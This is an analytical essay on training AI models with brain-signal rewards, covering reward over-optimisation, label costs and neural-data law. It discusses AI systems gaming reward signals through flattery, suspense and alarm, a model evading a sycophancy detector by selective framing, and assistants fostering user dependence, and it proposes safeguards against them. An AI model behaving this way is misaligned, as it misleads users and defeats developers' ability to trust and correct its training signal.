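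In *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), ten people memorised a target picture and then looked at other images while software used their EEG to choose and generate the next ones. Over ten rounds, participants rated the images as more and more similar to the target. In a separate task, the images became more pleasant, but the software used participants' ratings instead of EEG.

In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues showed that text can also be chosen to drive or suppress activity in the brain's language network. They used a language model to pick sentences that should have strong effects, and confirmed those effects in new people. Surprising sentences tended to produce stronger responses.

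These experiments targeted visual areas, the amygdala, the language network or features of the EEG. No published work appears to have optimised stimuli for the vmPFC or the ventral striatum, which may be harder to drive with a picture or a sentence. Images optimised for the amygdala also produced stronger responses than natural photographs in parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, which was not a target. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because people had to work harder to recognise slightly unnatural objects. If so, activity in a nearby value region could also rise for reasons unrelated to value.

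### Real responses without real value

A system that can drive the real neural signal doesn't need to exploit errors in the predictor, so a more accurate predictor would not stop it. The images that raised amygdala activity mostly showed faces with strong expressions, open mouths and visible teeth, and were of no use to the viewer.

Suppose a woman asks whether she should worry about a mole. A good answer lists the warning signs and explains when to see a doctor. An answer optimised for her brain response might open with a frightening case, mention a sign that most people miss but not identify it until the last paragraph, and praise her for asking. Alarm, suspense and flattery could all plausibly raise activity in brain regions that respond to importance or expected reward, but none of them improves the advice.

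Surprise is a special case, because the brain's best-known reward signal measures it directly. One assistant might always give answers worth 8 to the reader, while another alternates between answers worth 4 and 10. The reader starts by expecting 6, and after each answer her expectation moves halfway towards that answer's value.

| Answer | Steady: expected | Steady: received | Steady: error | Erratic: expected | Erratic: received | Erratic: error |
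|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | +2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | +1 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 | +0.5 | 7.5 | 4 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 7.75 | 8 | +0.25 | 5.75 | 10 | +4.25 |
| Total | | 32 | +3.75 | | 28 | +3.75 |

The steady assistant is more useful, but the prediction errors add up to the same total, so training on them would give a developer no reason to prefer that assistant.

A real recording may favour the erratic assistant even more. Dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so their rate can rise much further than it can fall. If the recording showed disappointments at half strength, the erratic assistant would score 6.5 and the steady one still 3.75. Alternating good and bad answers could then also raise the total without limit. At full strength this can't happen, because the errors in this example always add up to twice the rise in the reader's expectation.

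A system could also score well by keeping expectations low, for example by opening every answer with "This probably won't help, but". In principle, the developer could correct for this by asking readers to rate beforehand how good they expect the answer to be, then adding that rating to the error. For the steady assistant's fourth answer, the sum is 7.75 + 0.25 = 8, which is the true value. This works only if the recorded error and the rating are on the same scale.

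### What training for approval has already done

Flattery is the best-studied example of a response without matching value, although the evidence comes from ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a modest bias in the reward can take over a system's behaviour. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers another, the usual training objective leads to

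new share of agreeing answers = p × e^(g/β) / (p × e^(g/β) + 1 − p)

For users who hold a mistaken belief, p is the share of answers that agree with them before optimisation, g is the extra reward for agreeing, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If p = 20% and g = 1, optimising with β = 1 raises the share of agreeing answers to 40%. With β = 1/3, which permits more optimisation, the share rises to 83%. If the reward favoured correction by the same amount, the share would fall to about 1% at β = 1/3.

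Shapira and colleagues measured how common such a bias is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

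The same arithmetic would apply to suspense, alarm or anything else that raises a neural score. A bias that lowers a reward model's accuracy only slightly on a fixed set of answers could become the most obvious feature of the finished system.

Users may not object to flattery, either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a franker one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI withdrew an excessively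 flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### When the system changes its users

Both failures so far involve a reader who stays the same. The best evidence on what happens when the reader changes comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). "Neural" in the title refers to the AI's artificial neural network, and the researchers did not scan anyone's brain. They adjusted the network's internal activity to make an assistant more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that includes joking, simulating emotion and appearing to want a friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday over four weeks.

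In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cooler versions more. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who used those versions ended up about 6 points more interested in AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better.

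Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting without liking, and report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That share alone is weak evidence. Overall, 41% came to like the AI less and 68% came to want it more, so about 28% would show both if the two changes were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a cooler one, and one more for every 11 when the relationship-seeking version was combined with emotional topics. "Wanting" here means sadness at parting, which rose most in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access.

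An assistant trained on people's neural value signals can change those signals. For example, a user's value signal might start at 6 for a blunt assistant and 5 for a warm one, then shift to 4 and 7 after a month with the warm one. A developer who records her again will conclude that warmth was the right choice from the start, although the product created the preference. Some changes like this are welcome, such as learning to enjoy difficult books, but a later recording looks the same whether the user has acquired a taste or become dependent. And if activity in the ventral striatum follows wanting more closely than liking, a score based on it could keep rising while people enjoyed the product less.

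### A signal that people cannot veto

People can't control their brain responses the way they control their ratings, which seems the strongest reason to expect a neural target to be worse than ratings. Someone who enjoys a flattering answer can still notice the flattery and mark the answer down. If training used only a recording of her brain response, she would have no way to object.

The veto's value depends on how often people use it. People mostly don't veto sycophantic advice, since they rate it more highly. The veto should be more useful against tricks that work but also annoy people, such as a cliffhanger in the middle of medical advice.

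The best argument for using a neural signal is that a brain response is harder to fake than a rating. Paid raters can click at random, have a chatbot do the rating or vote strategically, and all of these would be much more difficult in a scanner. This protects the developer from dishonest raters but not from over-optimisation, which comes from the AI system. The system can get a high score without faking a brain response, either by exploiting the predictor or by producing content that really causes the response. Li and colleagues also point out that quite different images can produce similar EEG responses. The more kinds of content that lead to the same recording, the easier it is to get a high score without the content that people wanted.

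So a neural target would probably be worse than ratings if it replaced them. The lack of a veto matters much less where readers can overrule the neural signal.

### Safeguards

Developers usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked much like stopping early. At a given distance from the original model, the penalty made the answers no better. The developer therefore still has to know when to stop. The bound from Aouad and colleagues suggests stopping at a KL divergence of around log(pM), but nobody knows p for real prompts.

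A more practical method is to use two predictors. Chen and colleagues steered their images with one model of the brain and judged them with another, built on a different image-recognition system. A developer could do the same with text, train the second predictor on recordings from different readers, and stop optimising when the two scores diverge. If both predictors make the same mistakes, though, the scores may not diverge. The only sure check is to scan new people as they read the system's latest answers. If the predicted response has risen since the last round and the measured response hasn't, the system is exploiting the predictor.

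The developer can also retrain the predictor on those new recordings. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with fresh labels, adds b × d × log k to the final quality. Going from four rounds to sixteen therefore helps only as much as going from one to four. Fresh labels reduce the predictor's errors on unfamiliar text, but they don't reduce the share of optimisation that goes into noise.

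New brain recordings would not help against suspense or flattery, because they would only confirm that the brain responds to them. The developer needs explicit human ratings, and the result depends on how the reward combines them with the neural score. Suppose a suspenseful answer gets a rating of 3 and a neural score of 9, while a plain answer gets a rating of 7 and a neural score of 4. Adding the two scores favours the suspenseful answer, 12 to 11. Taking the lower of the two scores favours the plain answer, 4 to 3, because a high neural score can no longer make up for a low rating. This method would not catch flattery, since people also rate it highly.

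For flattery, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to keep agreement at its original level. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 point would hold it at 20%. They have not tested this exact correction, although they cite earlier work in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy. The correction requires a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, and a model optimised hard enough may learn to evade it, for example by agreeing through selective framing. A developer would also have to anticipate every other trick and build a similar detector for it.

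Changes in the user take weeks to appear, so detecting them requires welfare measures that the developer keeps out of training. If such a measure becomes part of the reward, the system can learn to exploit it too. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a good design to follow, with random assignment and the same health questionnaires before and after. But the questionnaires alone would not have revealed a problem. Emotional health differed between the relationship-seeking and cooler groups by 0.00 standard deviations, give or take about 0.05, even though attachment was visibly growing. A developer should therefore also track how much people enjoy the product, how much they miss it and whether they are glad they started.

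Recording brain signals from people who have never used the system would also make sense, because its effects on users then couldn't shift the target. But newcomers overrate a warm assistant. In the trial, most of the extra engagement they reported on the first day had disappeared by the twentieth conversation.

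## What would the data cost, and who may collect it?

On plausible assumptions, a label from an EEG recording costs about 11 times as much as a rating, and one from fMRI about 66 times as much. In the EEG experiment on satisfaction with generated images, each session lasted about an hour and a half, including an hour for 130 trials of roughly 28 seconds each and about 12 minutes for breaks. Zhang and colleagues then kept only 100 of the 130 prompt-image pairs, a loss of 23%.

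### The price of one label

Suppose a rater earns $20 an hour and takes a minute to compare two written answers. Each rating then costs 33 cents. For brain recordings, suppose the rater spends two hours in the laboratory, one of them comparing answers and the other taken up by fitting the equipment, calibrating the decoder for that person, resting and cleaning up. If 23% of the comparisons are again unusable, each session yields about 46 labels, so 100,000 labels take about 2,170 sessions.

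The other prices are also round assumptions: $40 an hour for a technician, $50,000 for each of two laboratory EEG systems, and $600 an hour for a scanner. American universities commonly charge between $500 and $1,000 an hour for scanner time.

| Method | Cost of one session | Usable labels per session | Cost per label | Cost of 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating alone | $20 (one hour) | 60 | $0.33 | $33,000 |
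| EEG | $120 (rater and technician, two hours) | 46 | $3.60, including the EEG systems | $360,000 |
| fMRI | $1,020 (the same, plus 1.5 hours of scanner time) | 46 | $22 | $2.2 million |

For the price of one EEG label, the developer could pay a rater to spend almost 11 minutes on a comparison instead of one minute. For the price of one fMRI label, the rater could spend 66 minutes, which is enough time to check many facts.

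Donoso argues that a developer should count only the extra cost of adding a recording to a rating session that would happen anyway. This is the right comparison, but it lowers the price of an EEG label only from $3.60 to $3.27. The rater's pay makes more difference when it is high. If a doctor earns $100 an hour, a rating costs $1.67 and an fMRI label costs about $26, or 15 times as much, compared with 66 times as much for a lower-paid rater.

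Donoso also suggests starting with simple EEG devices. Suppose raters work at home in two-hour shifts, spend ten minutes of each shift fitting a $500 headset, and each headset is used for 5,000 comparisons. With the same share of unusable recordings, a label costs about 60 cents, or 27 cents more than a rating. Price is no longer the main obstacle, but a cheap headset has few electrodes and picks up a lot of muscle activity. If noise is the only problem with ratings and a recording is worth a ninth of a rating, as in the earlier example, the extra 27 cents buys information that would cost less than 4 cents to get from more ratings.

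### How much data already exists

A dataset of 100,000 comparisons is not large by current standards. Anthropic released about 170,000 human comparisons in 2022, and Meta collected 1.4 million for its Llama 2 model in 2023. In 2025 the Skywork team assembled 40 million pairs for its reward models, with AI doing much of the labelling.

The Natural Scenes Dataset and the ABCD study are also big brain datasets, but neither could be used to teach a reward model which of two answers is better. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, eight people each spent 30 to 40 sessions in a powerful scanner and saw up to 10,000 photographs, most of them three times. They reported whether they had seen each picture before, not how much they liked it. The ABCD study, which follows nearly 12,000 American children, includes a reward task with about 100 trials per child. That makes more than a million trials in total,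 but they use only five kinds of cue, ranging from a large possible win to a large possible loss.

### Who can take part

A scanner's magnet is dangerous for people with some pacemakers, cochlear implants or metal fragments in the body. Researchers usually exclude pregnant women too, and people with claustrophobia or very large bodies often can't take part.

EEG studies have often excluded Black participants because the electrodes need contact with the scalp, which is hard to achieve through thick, tightly curled hair, braids or locs. In 2020 Arnelle Etienne and colleagues showed that electrodes built to fit between cornrows make much better contact, so the problem lies partly in the equipment. Dark hair and skin pigment also absorb some of the light that fNIRS relies on.

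The people who remain must also be willing and able to take part. Someone who distrusts technology companies will probably refuse to let one record her brain activity, and a parent with two jobs may not have two hours for a laboratory session. A developer could save nearly a fifth of the cost by bringing each person back ten times and calibrating only once per person, but about 180 people would then have to represent everyone.

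Weighting can correct some of the imbalance. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but only 5% of recordings. Multiplying the weight of its recordings by four restores its share but adds noise, so 100,000 recordings give only about as much precision as 68,000 equally weighted ones. The developer also can't learn from weighting whether members who agreed to be recorded have the same values as those who refused.

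Donoso acknowledges that cost may concentrate data collection in rich regions. He hopes that training on universal brain mechanisms would partly make up for this by reducing the cultural biases that come from text. The forecasting experiments give this some support, because accumbens activity predicted the preferences of people unlike those in the scanner. But a shared mechanism doesn't imply shared values, and people in Lagos and Oslo may compute value in the same way and still favour different advice about caring for an elderly parent.

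### People who cannot speak or type

Some people can give feedback only through a brain signal, so comparing its cost with that of a 33-cent click is irrelevant for them. Zhang and colleagues make this argument for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a form of motor neurone disease that can leave preferences intact while destroying the ability to express them. Even a yes-or-no signal would let such a person reject a badly worded message before an assistant sent it.

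If a decoder reads verdicts correctly 80% of the time, taking the majority of five readings would cut the error rate from 20% to about 6% if the errors were independent. However, someone tired of seeing the same message may produce the same error repeatedly. Calibration is harder, because a patient would have to start it while she could still give her verdicts in some other way.

Many people with ALS can still control their eyes and type with an eye tracker. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a brain implant turned one man's attempted speech into text with about 97% accuracy. Where these methods work, they seem better than a passive signal, because the person can say what is wrong and change his mind. The passive signal would help most where neither method is available or using them is exhausting.

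This is a good argument for an assistant that adapts to one person, but a much weaker one for training a general reward model on brain data, because one patient's signals would barely affect a model fitted to thousands of other people.

### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* suggest that decoding a paid annotator's satisfaction falls under the ban. They list satisfaction among the emotions and EEG among the sources of biometric data. Their definition of a workplace includes virtual spaces and covers contractors and volunteers as well as employees. They say that monitoring job satisfaction doesn't count as a medical use.

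A developer could argue that satisfaction with an answer is a judgement, not an emotion. That argument might hold for a signal fitted to auction bids, but the guidelines call for a broad reading and warn against getting around the ban by calling an emotion an attitude.

The exclusion for research is a better defence. The Act doesn't cover research and development on an AI system before its release, nor systems that exist solely for scientific research. A university experiment is therefore probably exempt. A company that decodes its annotators' brain signals every day has a weaker case. Under the guidelines, using a system in-house for the first time can count as putting it into service, so the decoder may be covered even while the chatbot it helps train is still in development.

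The developer might also fit the reward model directly to the recordings, without decoding anyone's emotions. The finished model would take only text as input, and the guidelines exclude systems that infer emotion from text alone. A regulator might still object to how the developer turned each recording into a score. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the question is open, but a cautious company should assume that the ban applies to paid annotators.

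The Act protects customers less than workers. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk", a category with extra duties for developers. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A company may therefore find it easier to decode its users' satisfaction than its staff's, provided it doesn't break the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation. A disabled employee's assistive device might qualify for the medical exception, but the guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices.

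Many annotators find work through online platforms, and a separate EU directive on platform work forbids those platforms to use automated monitoring systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological states. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

### American law

California has gone furthest in restricting the collection of brain data at work. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1883* (2026) bars employers, with some exceptions, from using AI surveillance tools that collect neural data or recognise emotion. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, and under the state's usual timetable it takes effect in January 2027.

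California's AB 1883 may not cover contractors. Its definition of neural data originally referred to the nervous system of a "worker" (Cooley, *Your Brain, Their Rules*, 2026), but the version that passed says "employee" (Barnes & Thornburg, *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance*). A developer might also argue that a headset for labelling answers isn't a surveillance tool. Annotators would have to rely on officials to enforce the law because an amendment removed their right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

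Four states also protect neural data through more general privacy laws.

| State | Main protection | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Treats neural data as sensitive, including that of employees | Applies only to businesses above certain thresholds |
| Colorado | Requires opt-in consent | Covers only data used, or intended for use, in identifying people |
| Connecticut | Requires opt-in consent | Covers the brain and spinal cord but not other nerves |
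| Montana | Requires express consent for collection, research use and disclosure | Excludes what can be inferred from physical signs of neural activity |

Colorado's law covers neural data only when it is used to identify someone, as *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025) points out. That limit could exclude most training labels, because a developer wants to know which answer a person valued, not who the person is. Colorado and Connecticut also exclude people acting as employees. Connecticut has the most directly relevant rule for volunteers, which requires companies to disclose whether they will use personal data to train large language models, according to *You Read My Mind* (Bass, Berry & Sims).

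No federal statute deals specifically with neural data. The MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study the subject, but Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* reports that Congress had not enacted any such bill as of 2026. Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* explains that the FTC can already pursue unfair or deceptive uses of brain data, but only case by case.

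*Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, 2026) argues that protecting neural data is not enough. For example, eye movements can reveal how confident a rater is, but a law that covers only measurements of the nervous system may not apply to them.

### Chile and UNESCO

In 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution, which now requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the provision, later bought an EEG headset from Emotiv and challenged how the company stored and used his recordings. Emotiv said it used anonymised data for research. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and held that agreeing to a product's terms was not consent for research. A developer who wanted to reuse recordings from customers' headsets in Chile would presumably need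 a separate, explicit agreement.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. The recommendation isn't binding, so it matters mainly as a guide for future national laws.

### Consent to discoveries nobody has made yet

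A rater who clicks on answer A knows roughly what she has disclosed, but one who lets a company store an hour of her brain activity doesn't, because later methods may extract information that nobody could decode at the time. Donoso counts this as an advantage, since future discoveries could make old recordings more valuable by "retroactively unlocking new neural signals of interest". But those signals might include early signs of an illness or the rater's reaction to a political message.

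Present decoders are limited. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories from fMRI scans of people listening to them. The decoder needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person, and people could defeat it by thinking about something else. But this defence works only during the recording, so people can't use it against a decoder that someone runs on their existing data ten years later.

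Donoso calls for stronger informed consent and for more protection of privacy, security, anonymity and ownership. Zhang and colleagues add encryption and safeguards against unauthorised decoding. These are sensible aims, but each has gaps:

- Encryption keeps out thieves, but not the company that holds the key.
- Removing names may not make a recording anonymous. In 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues matched people's scans to other scans of the same people, in a group of 126, with up to 94% accuracy.
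- A right to delete recordings doesn't remove what a reward model has already learned from them. The FTC has sometimes made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, but it doesn't do so whenever someone withdraws consent.
- One signature can't cover unknown uses. A company could ask again before each new kind of analysis, although it would then have to keep contact details that make the data less anonymous.

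A stricter rule would be to compute one agreed score per answer, on the rater's own device if possible, and delete the raw recording immediately. This would prevent most later attempts to learn more about the rater from the recording. It would also prevent researchers from checking the analysis, which matters because different teams can draw opposite conclusions from the same scans. A reasonable compromise might be to keep raw data from a small group of well-informed volunteers and only scores from everyone else.

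None of this helps an employee who is afraid to refuse. European data protection authorities say employees can rarely consent freely, because their employer has so much power over them. A bonus for wearing the headset would put more pressure on the raters who most need the money. A developer could instead offer the same work at the same pay without a headset, and have an outside organisation recruit the volunteers so managers never learn who declined.
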